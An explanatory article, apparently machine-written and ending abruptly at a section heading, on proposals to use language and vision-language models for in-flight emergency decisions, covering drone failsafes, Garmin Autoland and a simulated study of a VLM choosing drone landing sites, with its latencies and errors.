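# Language models in time-critical emergency decisions for aircraft and drones

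## Emergency decisions in flight and the part proposed for language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text that produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images as input. Researchers have proposed using both for in-flight emergency decisions, such as where a drone should land after an alarm or what an airline crew should do about a failed system. Deciding after a failure or hazard whether to continue, divert, return, land at once or end the flight is called contingency management. Pilots do most of this in crewed aircraft, while drones mostly follow fixed rules. Almost all experiments with language models have used simulators or sets of images.

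### How much time an emergency allows

Emergencies differ mainly in how much time there is to respond. Flying's *Managing Emergencies*, an article for pilots, separates "time" from "no-time" events and warns against rushing. Three categories are more useful for language models, because some models answer in a fraction of a second and others take nearly half a minute.

Immediate control actions must happen within seconds. If an engine fails just after take-off, the pilot immediately lowers the nose, from memory, to avoid a stall. A drone's flight controller corrects the drone's attitude many times a second.

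Choosing where to land takes seconds to minutes, and the aircraft's height limits the time available. A light aeroplane that glides at 70 knots and moves nine feet forward for every foot it sinks loses nearly 800 feet a minute. An engine failure at 3,000 feet therefore leaves the pilot just under four minutes to find a field and reach it, and one at 800 feet leaves about a minute.

Crews usually have minutes to troubleshoot or divert. *Responding to Airborne Emergencies*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how screens, sounds and lights alert the crew, who then work through checklists while controllers give their requests priority. According to *Emergency Communications*, a guide to emergency radio procedure, the crew may continue to the planned destination, divert, descend quickly or put the aircraft in a safe position. They can decide to divert at once, but they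 normally need to coordinate the diversion with air traffic control.

A single emergency can involve all of these. The pilot with the dead engine first lowers the nose, then picks a field, and then tries the restart checklist if there is enough height left.

### Aviate, navigate, communicate

Student pilots learn to aviate, navigate and communicate, in that order, in such moments. Aviating means controlling the aircraft's attitude, airspeed and altitude. Navigating means working out where the aircraft is and where it should go, and communicating means talking to controllers or anyone else outside. The FAA's *Fly the Aircraft First* (2015) tells pilots to delay a reply to air traffic control, or not to reply at all, if replying would put control of the aircraft at risk. Its example of failure is Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed TriStar whose crew became absorbed in a faulty indicator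 light for the nose landing gear in December 1972. None of the four professional aviators in the cockpit was watching the flight path. The aircraft descended into the Everglades near Miami, and 101 of the 176 people on board died.

Airlines guard against this by dividing the work between two pilots. Under the FAA's non-binding guidance, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path and stays engaged even with the autopilot on. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft's state and systems, calls out deviations, intervenes if necessary, and in practice usually runs the checklists too. Before doing anything distracting, the pilot flying hands over control aloud, and the other pilot accepts it aloud. An airline's procedures may also have the pilot monitoring take control if the pilot flying doesn't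 answer two successive challenges. When monitoring, a pilot should also consider that the displays may be wrong and look for evidence either way.

The FAA attributes many crew errors in emergencies to the limits of human thinking under stress, competing tasks and time pressure, and warns that pressure can lead to "looking without seeing". An assistant that found the right checklist or compared the weather at six airports could relieve a crew under this pressure. Whether it helps depends on how much attention the crew needs to read and check its advice.

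### What ordinary drones do already

A drone has no crew aboard, and the emergency may be the loss of its radio link to the operator, so its autopilot has failsafes, which are preset responses to listed triggers. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual page for a widely used open-source autopilot, lists the possible actions in order of severity: a warning, holding position, returning to the launch point, landing, stopping the motors, and terminating the flight, which can mean releasing a parachute. Triggers include a low battery, a lost link, a lost position estimate, and crossing a geofence, a boundary that software is meant to keep the aircraft within. For most triggers, the drone first holds for a set number of seconds so that the operator can notice and override the failsafe. If several triggers occur together, the autopilot takes the most severe action.

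ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, works similarly. One setting described in ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* returns a multicopter to its launch point when it loses radio contact, or lands it immediately if GPS is unusable. Even if contact returns, the copter stays in that mode until the pilot selects another. *Battery Failsafe* lists landing and return as options for a low battery. *Plane Failsafe Function* explains that a fixed-wing drone can circle for a while to regain a lost signal before taking a longer-term action.

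These presets act immediately, need no outside computer, and let an operator know before take-off what the drone will do. However, they depend on correct setup. PX4 can trigger a return when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home, but if nobody has entered the battery's capacity, this trigger may never activate, and no warning appears. The only protection is then a cruder trigger based on battery level. Even when the presets are set up correctly, landing at the current position is safe only if the ground there is clear.

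### The argument for using a language model

Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drones that Think on their Feet* that safety engineers who write recovery rules by hand cannot foresee the range of situations a drone will meet. They find the same weakness in more advanced recovery methods. Some steer the drone to a safe area chosen in advance and do not choose another if that area becomes unsafe on the way. Others learn from earlier successful recoveries and may struggle if a failure calls for a manoeuvre that none of those recoveries contained. Software that searches for flat ground can also mistake still water for a landing site.

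Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* that flat ground is not always safe to land on. Laser scanners and depth cameras measure slope and roughness, but a flat lawn may be full of people and a smooth car park full of moving cars. Some hazards also depend on the time, so a school playground is a bad choice at ten on a weekday morning but a possible one at midnight. A model trained on a very large body of text has learned a good deal about schools, car parks and opening hours, and can in principle connect these facts to a picture without anyone having written a rule for playgrounds.

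A rule can reject a flat roof crowded with people as a landing site once a detector has labelled the people, so this case is a weak illustration of the need for a language model. *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning for Interpretable Safe UAV Landing* (2025) describes a checker that turns an image into a graph of objects and their relations, then applies explicit rules. One rule marks a paved area as hazardous if it contains people, dogs, bicycles or cars. The checker also logs which rules produced each verdict. A language model can write a justification too, but that justification is also generated text and is not guaranteed to report what determined the choice.

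If language models have an advantage over rules, it should be in handling hazards that nobody has listed. The rule-based checker's rules came from 72 images, which can't cover every hazard in a city. But unlisted hazards are also the hardest to test for, since a test set contains only what its makers thought of. It is also uncertain whether language models can handle the physics. A model that knows a playground is empty at midnight must also judge whether the aircraft can glide that far. *PilotBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for general aviation, starts from the question of whether models trained mainly on text can reason reliably about how aircraft move while keeping to strict safety limits.

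### How the models answer, and why the time and the answer vary

An LLM breaks its input into tokens. The network uses these to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. In a VLM, another component turns patches of the image into lists of numbers that the network processes alongside the text.

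Latency, the time between sending a model its input and receiving its complete answer, follows from this loop:

latency ≈ transmission + queueing + reading the input + (number of output tokens × time per token)

Larger models generally take longer per token, and a model that reasons step by step writes more tokens. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, had models extract a few fields from a spoken-style request, a task with a very short answer. Within one family of models on one processor, the median time rose from about 0.2 seconds for the smallest model to about 0.7 seconds for the largest. Ortiz and colleagues asked VLMs to choose a landing site and give detailed reasons, and measured average times from under 4 to nearly 26 seconds depending on the model. In the glide described earlier, the aircraft loses about 340 feet of height in 26 seconds. Some queries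 take longer than the average because answer length and the load on a shared server vary.

The content of the answer varies as well. Software commonly draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and one different token early in an answer can change everything after it. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. With scores *z* and temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*), so a low temperature concentrates the choice on the highest-scoring tokens. Always taking the top token removes the random draw, and Yuan and colleagues ran their models this way. Small differences can still occur because a server that processes requests in batches may add numbers in a different order, and the rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. A drone's answers could vary even if the model were perfectly repeatable,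 because its camera never delivers exactly the same frame twice.

Where the model runs affects both speed and quality. Ortiz and colleagues compare three places:

- Onboard the drone, the model needs no radio link and avoids transmission delay. It must be small, and small models give up some depth of reasoning.
- At the edge, meaning a ground station, a nearby base station or a more powerful drone in the same group, a medium-sized model can run with a short link.
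- In the cloud, the largest models are available. The drone then depends on a network connection throughout the emergency.

A lost link is one of the standard failsafe triggers, so the aircraft may be unable to reach a cloud model in the emergency it was meant for. Operators also cannot run the best commercial models onboard, because their makers offer them only through the cloud. Onboard and edge systems are therefore more likely to use open models.

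### Three grades of authority

Ortiz and colleagues rejected letting a VLM decide where and how to land directly from raw images because they feared that an invented object, an inconsistent answer or a sudden delay could lead to a catastrophe. The damage such a failure can do depends on how much authority the model has, which varies widely between proposals.

The most limited role for a language model is to advise a pilot, who still decides and acts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes language-based assistants spreading from flight booking into decision support for flight operations, including the order in which arriving aircraft should land. The person receiving the advice is a safeguard only if they check it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it against other evidence, weakens this safeguard most when time is short.

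With more authority, the model chooses from a list of options that engineers or conventional software have prepared, so it can do no worse than the worst option. How much protection this gives depends on the list. Engineers can check a fallback plan (a prepared manoeuvre that takes the aircraft to a state considered safe) long before the flight, but nobody has checked a patch of ground that a detector proposed two seconds ago because it looked flat.

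A language model has the most authority when it issues commands that the aircraft carries out, such as a waypoint, a change of height, or an order to land. Designers can still limit what the model does. In run-time assurance, for example, engineers pair a function they cannot assure with a simpler monitor that they can. The monitor keeps the function within set bounds, and blocks it or takes over when necessary. Regulators require more rigorous development when a failure could have worse consequences.

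Yuan and colleagues propose one of the most ambitious plans for putting language models in command of drones, a five-level scale on which the model takes over from one conventional component after another.

| Level | What the model produces | What stays outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. LLM-as-Parser | Start, destination and places of interest, taken from the pilot's words | Route, path and trajectory planning; a safety pilot |
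| 2. LLM-as-Route-Planner | The sequence of places to visit | Path and trajectory planning; a safety pilot |
| 3. LLM-as-Path-Planner | Waypoints, including height | Trajectory planning; a safety pilot |
| 4. LLM-as-Executor | The full trajectory, with take-off and landing patterns | A safety pilot |
| 5. LLM-as-Autopilot | The drone's actions, with explanations | A human whom the model can ask for help |

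Only Level 1 exists. The system successfully planned more than 97% of 2,000 trips between random pairs of US airports, but the trips were routine and conventional algorithms did the planning. At this level, the model cannot use the information that a flight is an urgent medicine delivery, because its designers gave it no field for recording urgency. Yuan and colleagues themselves consider current LLMs too limited for safety-critical drone operations.

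In Yuan and colleagues' account of Level 5, the LLM-as-Autopilot would respond to a bird strike by stabilising the aircraft, assessing all its systems, asking for human help if the damage warranted it, and warning other drones about the birds. It would work through software interfaces to maps, air traffic data and the flight controls rather than move the control surfaces itself. But a damaged aircraft must be stabilised within seconds, and a model that needs several seconds for one answer would have to leave that step to a conventional controller. The model would still diagnose the problem and choose what to do next, and Yuan and colleagues name pilot-level judgement across the full range of situations as the key challenge still to be met.

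## Garmin Autoland: an emergency landing chosen by conventional software

Garmin Autoland lands a light aircraft or small business jet when the pilot cannot. It uses conventional software, with no language model, to choose an airport and runway, fly there, land and stop. Garmin, a maker of cockpit electronics, obtained the first approval in May 2020. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had the system by October 2026. Autoland already makes one of the decisions that researchers want to give to language models, and it has full authority because it also flies the aircraft.

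### How Autoland starts

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a marked button, and it can also start on its own. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for pilots and controllers, lists the automatic triggers: a long period without action by the pilot, unstable flight that has kept the autopilot in its levelling mode for some time, and a loss of cabin pressure.

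Losing cabin pressure is dangerous because a pilot short of oxygen can become confused and then unconscious. The autopilot first makes an emergency descent. By default, it turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet, though the aircraft's manufacturer can change these settings. If nobody has cancelled the descent by the time the aircraft reaches the set altitude, Autoland starts.

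Autoland waits before taking control so that the people on board can cancel a false alarm. The delay lasts up to ten seconds after someone presses the button, and two minutes after an automatic trigger. The pilot can also take back control at any time afterward with the autopilot disconnect button. Unwanted activations do happen. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), describes a Cirrus jet that was struck by an unidentified object while approaching Austin, Texas, in September 2024. The pilot reported that the impact had set off Autoland. Preliminary data from the maintenance computer showed two activations of ten seconds each, and the pilot landed the jet.

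### How it chooses an airport and runway

Autoland chooses from the airports in Garmin's navigation database. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, it looks within 200 nautical miles (370 km), or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter. The airport must have a published satellite-based approach, a surveyed path down to the runway. Garmin's 2019 announcement, in AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*, specifies an approach with lateral and vertical guidance. The runway must also suit the aircraft type. Autoland is unlikely to pick a government airfield, an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year, or one that requires a steep descent.

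The software then ranks the remaining airports. According to Twin & Turbine, a magazine for owners of such aircraft, the software weights many criteria, including fuel on board, runway length, airspace, current weather, terrain, and whether the airport has a control tower. The weights determine, for example, how many extra miles the aircraft will fly to reach a longer runway. The ranking takes 0.8 seconds or less. Some of the vision-language models in the previous section took nearly 26 seconds to choose a landing site, although they also had to interpret images.

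Before any flight, Garmin's engineers decided how Autoland would handle difficult trade-offs. Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* describes complex decision trees built into the system and gives the example of a nearby airport where the only runway with a suitable approach has a tailwind. The engineers first asked how pilots make such choices, and Garmin's test pilots then vetted the criteria and their weights.

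Autoland can change its destination during the flight if precipitation at the first airport exceeds the permitted level, according to *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). If it finds no suitable airport, which could happen over an ocean but is very unlikely in Europe, the aircraft may climb and keep searching.

### How it lands and what it tells people

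Once active, Autoland sets the aircraft's transponder to 7700, the emergency code, and transmits a Mayday call. It normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, giving controllers time to move other aircraft out of the way. It then transmits a second message with the aircraft's position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes left until landing. It sends further messages at intervals, including on the airport's own frequency once the aircraft is within 12 nautical miles.

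The aircraft's screens show the route and the time to landing, and a recorded voice announces the manoeuvres. Passengers must keep their hands and feet off the controls, which move by themselves. A passenger in a front seat can talk to air traffic controllers by following prompts on a touchscreen, and the automatic messages pause while they talk.

Controllers cannot direct the aircraft. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to US controllers, warns them that their transmissions may go unanswered.

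The aircraft descends to the point where the final approach begins, circling there if it needs to lose height. It follows the approach using satellite positioning and a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. Just before touchdown, Autoland raises the nose to soften the landing, then brakes to a stop on the runway. On some aircraft types it also shuts down the engines. It does not taxi off the runway, so it transmits a warning that a disabled aircraft is there.

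### The first use in a real emergency

Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, near Denver, Colorado. The aircraft, a Beechcraft King Air B200 twin-engine turboprop, was flying from Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and Autoland then engaged automatically, and Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport. The aircraft landed there at 2:19 p.m., 36 minutes after take-off, according to the flight-tracking data in Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*.

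Both pilots were able to fly. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reports the operator's explanation that the pilots left the system engaged because of the "complexity" of the situation and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Unless this aircraft had unusual settings, they had the whole descent and then two minutes to cancel Autoland.

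Their decision is defensible because pilots may not be able to tell how well they are thinking after a sudden loss of pressure, and letting the system fly left both of them free to monitor it. However, Franklin writes that a pilot who is fully capable of landing should not use Autoland. On this flight, Autoland also wrongly gave "pilot incapacitation" as the reason for the emergency in its radio messages, because Garmin's fixed set of messages has none for a conscious crew who have decided to let the system fly. ABC News, which published Sweeney and Ali's report, at first repeated the error and later corrected it.

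It is unclear why the pilots did not correct the message by radio. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The FAA said it was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, said it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Neither agency appears to have published a report, so the account of what happened in the cockpit still comes from the operator. That account is consistent with AIN's report that the aircraft left the next day at 11,000 feet, which is low enough to fly without cabin pressure.

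The event was also a weak test of how well Autoland chooses an airport, because the system may have taken the pilots where they were already going. AvBrief reports that Rocky Mountain Metropolitan was the flight's intended destination, and Autoland's candidates include the destination in the flight plan.

### Why regulators could approve it

One successful landing is far too few to estimate how often Autoland would fail, so the case for trusting it depends on the certification work and testing that came before. EASA began working with the FAA and Garmin on certification in 2017, three years before the first approval. By the spring of 2019, according to Twin & Turbine, Garmin had completed 800 flights in one aircraft type, the Piper M600.

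Testing of this kind is informative because Autoland's designers fixed the inputs, the options and the rule for choosing among them before the flight. They know where each input comes from, so they can specify what should happen if it is missing. For example, the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that an aircraft that loses its GPS signal continues straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns.

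The options are also known in advance, since they are runways in a database. Testers can run the selection on the ground from thousands of positions, with different amounts of fuel and different weather, and ask pilots whether they agree with the choices. With fixed weights, the same inputs produce the same ranking every time, whereas a language model that draws its tokens at random can give different answers to the same input. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers show that their code meets written requirements, and engineers can write requirements for a ranking like this one.

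Autoland makes only one kind of landing, and only in aircraft types for which regulators have approved it. The Piper M600 was the first type approved. Pilatus did not obtain FAA and EASA approval for its PC-12 Pro, a single-engine turboprop, until September 2026 (Daleo, *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro*, 2026).

Finally, the approval covers only emergencies. Without Autoland, an aircraft whose only pilot is unconscious may fly on until it runs out of fuel, so even an imperfect landing system is a great improvement. A language model that advises an airline crew on where to divert must meet a higher standard, because the crew could make a good decision without it.

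### What Autoland cannot do

Autoland does not respond to hazards outside its inputs. The Civil Aviation Authority and the FAA have published its limits so that other pilots and controllers know what to expect.

| Hazard or event | What Autoland does |
|---|---|
| Terrain and known obstacles | Avoids them, using a database that may be out of date |
| Bad weather | Avoids it if suitable data arrive by datalink |
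| A closed runway | Rejects airports clearly listed as closed, but only with recent software |
| Vehicles or people on the runway | Lands anyway |
| Other aircraft | Takes no avoiding action |
| Instructions from controllers | Keeps to its own route |

IFATCA says that an aircraft under Autoland can follow the instructions of its collision-avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. But the FAA says that Autoland has no link to that system, and the Civil Aviation Authority says that Autoland will not respond to its instructions.

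Autoland's handling of closed runways shows how engineers extend a system with fixed inputs and rules. In 2020 the FAA told controllers that Autoland did not account for closures. By 2024, according to the Civil Aviation Authority, recent versions could read digital notices to pilots and would reject an airport that the notices "unambiguously" listed as closed. Garmin had to add a source of data and a rule for using it, and some aircraft still had the older software. Ambiguous notices remain a problem. A language model might interpret an unclear notice correctly from its wording, but it might also misread it.

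A more serious limit is that Autoland can land only at an airport, and it may not work after a mechanical failure or once the fuel has run out. It therefore cannot help a pilot whose only engine has failed and who must glide to a field. Navigation databases also don't record whether there are cattle in that field on the day. Drones often face the same difficulty, because a drone in trouble over a city may have to land in a park or car park that has no published approach.

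Nobody can list all the possible landing sites away from airports, or all the relevant hazards, before a flight. Proposals to use language models mainly address this problem, but the systems they describe are much harder to test than Autoland. Engineers can check Autoland's choices across every airport in its database, but they can test a vision-language model only on a sample of places, which probably won't include the field below the aircraft in a real emergency.

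## A drone that asks a vision-language model where to land

Ortiz and colleagues, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, built a system in which a vision-language model (VLM) chooses where a drone should land, and tested it in a simulated city. The VLM picks from a short list of surfaces that other software has just found, and a conventional controller flies the drone.

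An alarm starts the system. The cause could be a failed sensor, a cyberattack or a sudden change in the weather. Ortiz and colleagues assume that the camera, motors and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) still work, so their experiments don't cover a drone with a broken motor or a blinded camera.

### From camera image to touchdown

The system works in rounds of four steps:

1. A neural network estimates the distance to every point in a single downward photograph. Software keeps the regions where this distance changes smoothly from pixel to pixel, because they are probably flat, and discards any that are too small.
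2. The VLM receives up to five image crops, each showing one flat region. It ranks them from most to least suitable and explains its reasons.
3. The drone flies sideways until it is above the centre of the top-ranked crop.
4. The VLM receives a close-up of the site and answers 1 to confirm the landing or 0 to cancel it.

For the third step, the software must turn a pixel into a real position. A lidar point at distance *z* below the camera, and at offsets *x* and *y* from the line straight down, appears in the image at the pixel

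*u* = *f* · *x* / *z* + *c*ₓ,  *v* = *f* · *y* / *z* + *c*ᵧ

where *f* is the camera's focal length and (*c*ₓ, *c*ᵧ) is the point where the camera's axis meets the image. The software calculates this pixel for every lidar point and picks the point that falls nearest to the centre of the crop. It then uses the drone's heading to convert that point into map coordinates.

After a confirmation, the drone descends part of the way and normally begins another round, in case a person or vehicle has appeared. Once the drone is within five metres of the surface, the conventional controller completes the landing. If the first step finds no flat region, the software divides the photograph into quarters and the VLM picks a direction to try.

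### Two rooftops, one of them clear

Ortiz and colleagues first staged two scenes with an obvious right answer. Each scene had two rooftops, one clear and one cluttered with rubble or air-conditioning units. They ran each step 20 times with six models. Five ran in the cloud, and the sixth, the open model InternVL 2.5, ran on a computer on the local network.

| Model | Scene 1: ranking | Scene 1: confirmation | Scene 2: ranking | Scene 2: confirmation | Mean response time |
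|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.8 s |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 95% | 100% | 75% | 15.2 s |
| GPT-5-nano | 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 16.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.8 s |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 20% | 7.2 s |
| InternVL 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.6 s |

Choosing at random between the two roofs would score about 50% in ranking, so GPT-5-nano's 20% in the first scene points to a consistent mistake. It often rejected good roofs because their tiles looked "shingled" or "uneven", although the prompt told it to ignore surface textures unless they clearly indicated an obstruction. Mistral Large 3 failed most of its confirmations in the second scene because it mistook the roof for a brick or stone wall.

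The confirmation scores appear to measure how often a model approved a clear roof, so a model that approved every roof would score 100%. The trials therefore provide little evidence of whether the confirmation step catches dangerous sites, which is its purpose.

The rest of the system worked adequately. The software's rectangles around flat regions overlapped the true roofs by 87% in the first scene and 60% in the second, and the drone stopped about a metre from its target in both. SAM, a general-purpose image segmentation model, outlined the roofs more accurately, with overlaps of 95% and 79%, but Ortiz and colleagues did not adopt it because it needs much more computing power and cannot tell a safe roof from a busy road.

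### More context and worse weather

Ortiz and colleagues widened the crops by 20%, 30% and 40%, expecting the models to choose better if they could see more of the surroundings. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini still chose correctly every time in the first scene. InternVL was also perfect at 20% and 30%, but at 40% it failed every trial, describing the clear roof as covered in objects. GPT-5-nano scored between 15% and 25% with the wider crops and up to 70% when it also received the whole photograph. A margin that suits one model may therefore not suit another, and a small change in the margin can have a large effect.

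They then ran complete landings in the two scenes, leaving out InternVL because of hardware limits. GPT-5 landed safely every time. GPT-5-mini succeeded in more than 90% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in at least 80%, with occasional landings on roads. Mistral Large 3 did worst, often choosing roads or highways in the second scene.

Fog and rain made little difference to the two best models. GPT-5 landed safely in 95% to 100% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90% to 100%. Mistral Large 3's success rate ranged from 30% to 90% and was highest in fog.

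These scenes always included a good roof to land on. The results show that the system's parts work together and that the larger models can recognise an easy answer, but a real emergency may not have one.

### Twenty landings in a simulated city

For a harder test, Ortiz and colleagues started the drone from 20 points spread evenly across a large simulated city with moving cars and pedestrians. They used only GPT-5 with plain crops, the combination that had succeeded every time in the staged scenes. They judged the safety of each landing themselves.

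The drone landed safely 15 times, always on an open roof. It landed twice on roofs crowded with air-conditioning equipment and twice on highways. In the remaining run, it reached the limit of ten rounds without an approved site, and the system forced a landing. More than half of the runs finished within two rounds, and the safe landings took 2.2 rounds on average.

One failure in every four runs is far too many for routine use over a city, although 20 runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Whether the VLM is an improvement depends on what the drone would do without it. An autopilot preset to land immediately would descend onto whatever was below, which in some of these 20 places would have been a street. But Ortiz and colleagues did not test any other method from the same starting points, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 15 safe landings needed a VLM and how many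 the drone could have made by choosing the largest flat roof.

*NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own landing system with a small VLM and other methods in 72 simulated scenes. The system labels the objects in an image and applies fixed rules about them, such as keeping away from people and walls. A language model helped to draft the rules beforehand but is not used during the flight. The system chose a safe point in 61 scenes, compared with 37 for the VLM, Phi-3.5-Vision, and 57 for the best of the other methods, which uses a neural network to mark safe areas in the image.

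The rules also took only about one second per image on a small computer suitable for a drone. Phi-3.5-Vision did not fit in that computer's memory. The comparison does not show whether a large cloud model would beat the rules, because Phi-3.5-Vision is much weaker than GPT-5. But it suggests that a designer who must keep everything on board should try rules first. The rules' weakness is that they depend on the software's labels. In one scene, the software labelled pipes as paving, so the rules gave a wrong answer.

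### Five rounds above a highway

The system can keep returning to a bad choice, as it did in one of the two highway landings. In that flight, the drone started above an area with few suitable surfaces in view.

| Round | The VLM's first choice | What the close-up showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A highway with no traffic | A vehicle had arrived | Landing cancelled |
| 2 | The same stretch, clear again | Still clear | Partial descent |
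| 3 | The highway | Still clear | Another round |
| 4 | The highway, apparently clear | Traffic had arrived | Landing cancelled |
| 5 | The highway, despite a vehicle on it | The vehicle had gone | Landed |

The confirmation step worked as intended in rounds 1 and 4, when it caught vehicles that had arrived after the first photograph. But it checks only whether the site is clear at that moment. A gap between two cars on a highway passes this check, and the drone eventually landed in one.

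Ortiz and colleagues argue that one advantage of VLMs over ordinary obstacle detectors is that they can predict traffic returning to an empty road. In the first round, the VLM's output did include the warning that "risk remains from potential oncoming traffic", but the VLM still ranked the highway first.

The prompt may explain part of this. Ortiz and colleagues write that the VLM did not follow an explicit instruction to avoid highways, but the prompts in their appendix contain no such instruction. They require a surface that is flat and clear of people and obstructions, and an empty highway meets those conditions. The prompts also tell the VLM to select the lowest-risk surface if none is perfectly safe, and state that it "MUST always return a clear selection (never refuse)".

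The order to choose a surface makes sense because a drone that cannot stay in the air will come down somewhere, and a refusal would waste time without producing a better site. But it also prevents the VLM from reporting that every surface in view is bad and that the drone should look elsewhere. The VLM can cancel a landing in the confirmation step, but the system then starts again from almost the same position, with much the same surfaces and the same order to choose one.

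Whether the drone should look elsewhere depends on how long it can stay in the air. With ten minutes left, it should probably leave the highway and search for a roof, but with 30 seconds left, a gap in the traffic might be the best site available. The VLM couldn't tell these situations apart because the prompts included only the need for an emergency landing, not what had failed or how many minutes remained.

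Ortiz and colleagues propose using stronger wording about future risk and searching further away when the first view shows no good landing site. A designer could also leave the VLM out of this part of the decision. If software can label a surface as a road, a fixed rule can rank it below every usable roof, and the controller can compare the remaining flight time with the time a wider search would take.

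### Birds that were not there

The run that reached the limit of ten rounds began similarly. For six rounds, the VLM chose sections of one highway and then cancelled because of vehicles, while the drone drifted from lane to lane. In round 7, it chose part of a neighbouring roof but cancelled because of pipes and the nearby edge.

In round 8, the VLM chose the whole roof. Its assessment of the close-up listed several open gravel areas large enough for the drone and away from the equipment, yet it did not confirm the landing. In round 9, it approved a different roof with a warning to avoid a cluster of vents in the middle. The controller could not act on this warning because it receives only a 1 or a 0 and steers the drone to the centre of the chosen crop. A VLM that could mark a point in the image would be more useful than one that can only accept or reject the whole site.

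In round 10, the drone was above a usable roof, but the VLM cancelled the landing because it wrongly detected two birds near the touchdown point. Ortiz and colleagues think it mistook pipes for birds. This was the last of the system's ten rounds, so it forced a landing.

An invented obstacle is less dangerous than a real one that the VLM misses, because the usual result is a delay. But delay is harmful in an emergency, and in this run the final decision came from a counter instead of the VLM, regardless of what was below. The drone may have landed on a suitable roof, but only by luck.

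The VLM also made the opposite error in the same 20 runs by approving the two roofs crowded with equipment. Making it more cautious would probably prevent some of those landings but cause more false alarms like the one with the birds. Ortiz and colleagues suggest further confirmations or checks against other sensors. A second photograph a few seconds later could help distinguish birds from pipes, since birds tend to move, but asking GPT-5 again would take nearly half a minute.

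### How much time the answers take

The time that the drone spends waiting for the VLM is roughly

model time = rounds × calls per round × mean latency

Each round needs two calls, one to rank the surfaces and one to confirm the choice. At the average of 2.2 rounds, GPT-5 takes 2.2 × 2 × 25.8 seconds, or about 113 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash would take about 17 seconds. Runs with more rounds take proportionally longer:

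| Model | 2.2 rounds (average safe landing) | 5 rounds (the highway run) | 10 rounds (the limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 113 s | 258 s | 516 s |
| InternVL 2.5 | 38 s | 86 s | 172 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 s | 38 s | 75 s |

These are estimates. The city test used only GPT-5, and another model might need more rounds. The latencies are averages from the staged scenes, and confirming a site, which involves one image, may be quicker than ranking sites. The figures also leave out the time to find flat surfaces, fly to the site and descend.

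A small drone with a well-charged battery has enough time for the average case. DJI (2021) lists a maximum flight time of 31 minutes for its Air 2S camera drone, and 113 seconds is about 6% of that. At 10% charge, the drone has about three minutes at most. GPT-5 would use nearly two of them, leaving little more than a minute for all the flying. In a run of ten rounds, waiting for the model's answers alone would use 28% of a full battery.

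Existing drones reserve the last of the battery for the descent. According to DJI's manual for the Mavic Pro, the drone lands automatically once the battery holds only enough charge to descend from its current height. During this kind of landing, the pilot of a Phantom 4 Pro can hold the drone at its current height and steer it to a better place, according to DJI's *Phantom 4 Pro/Pro+ User Manual* (2016). A VLM could do this if no pilot is watching, but it would have to answer within seconds.

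A failing battery can give even less warning. In a comment on AirData, a website for drone flight records, one user describes a drone that took off with more than half its charge, reported critically low voltage 21 seconds later, and came down hard a few seconds after that. In those last few seconds, Gemini 2.5 Flash might have answered once, and GPT-5 might not have answered at all. This is a single anecdote and doesn't show how common such failures are.

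The photograph also goes out of date while the drone waits for an answer. A car at 50 km/h travels about 360 metres in the 25.8 seconds GPT-5 takes to answer, so an empty road in the photograph is weak evidence that the road is still empty when the answer arrives. The delay affects the confirmation as well as the ranking, because the confirming photograph is also nearly half a minute old when the drone starts to descend. In the time Gemini 2.5 Flash takes to answer, the same car travels about 50 metres.

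### Faster answers and their price

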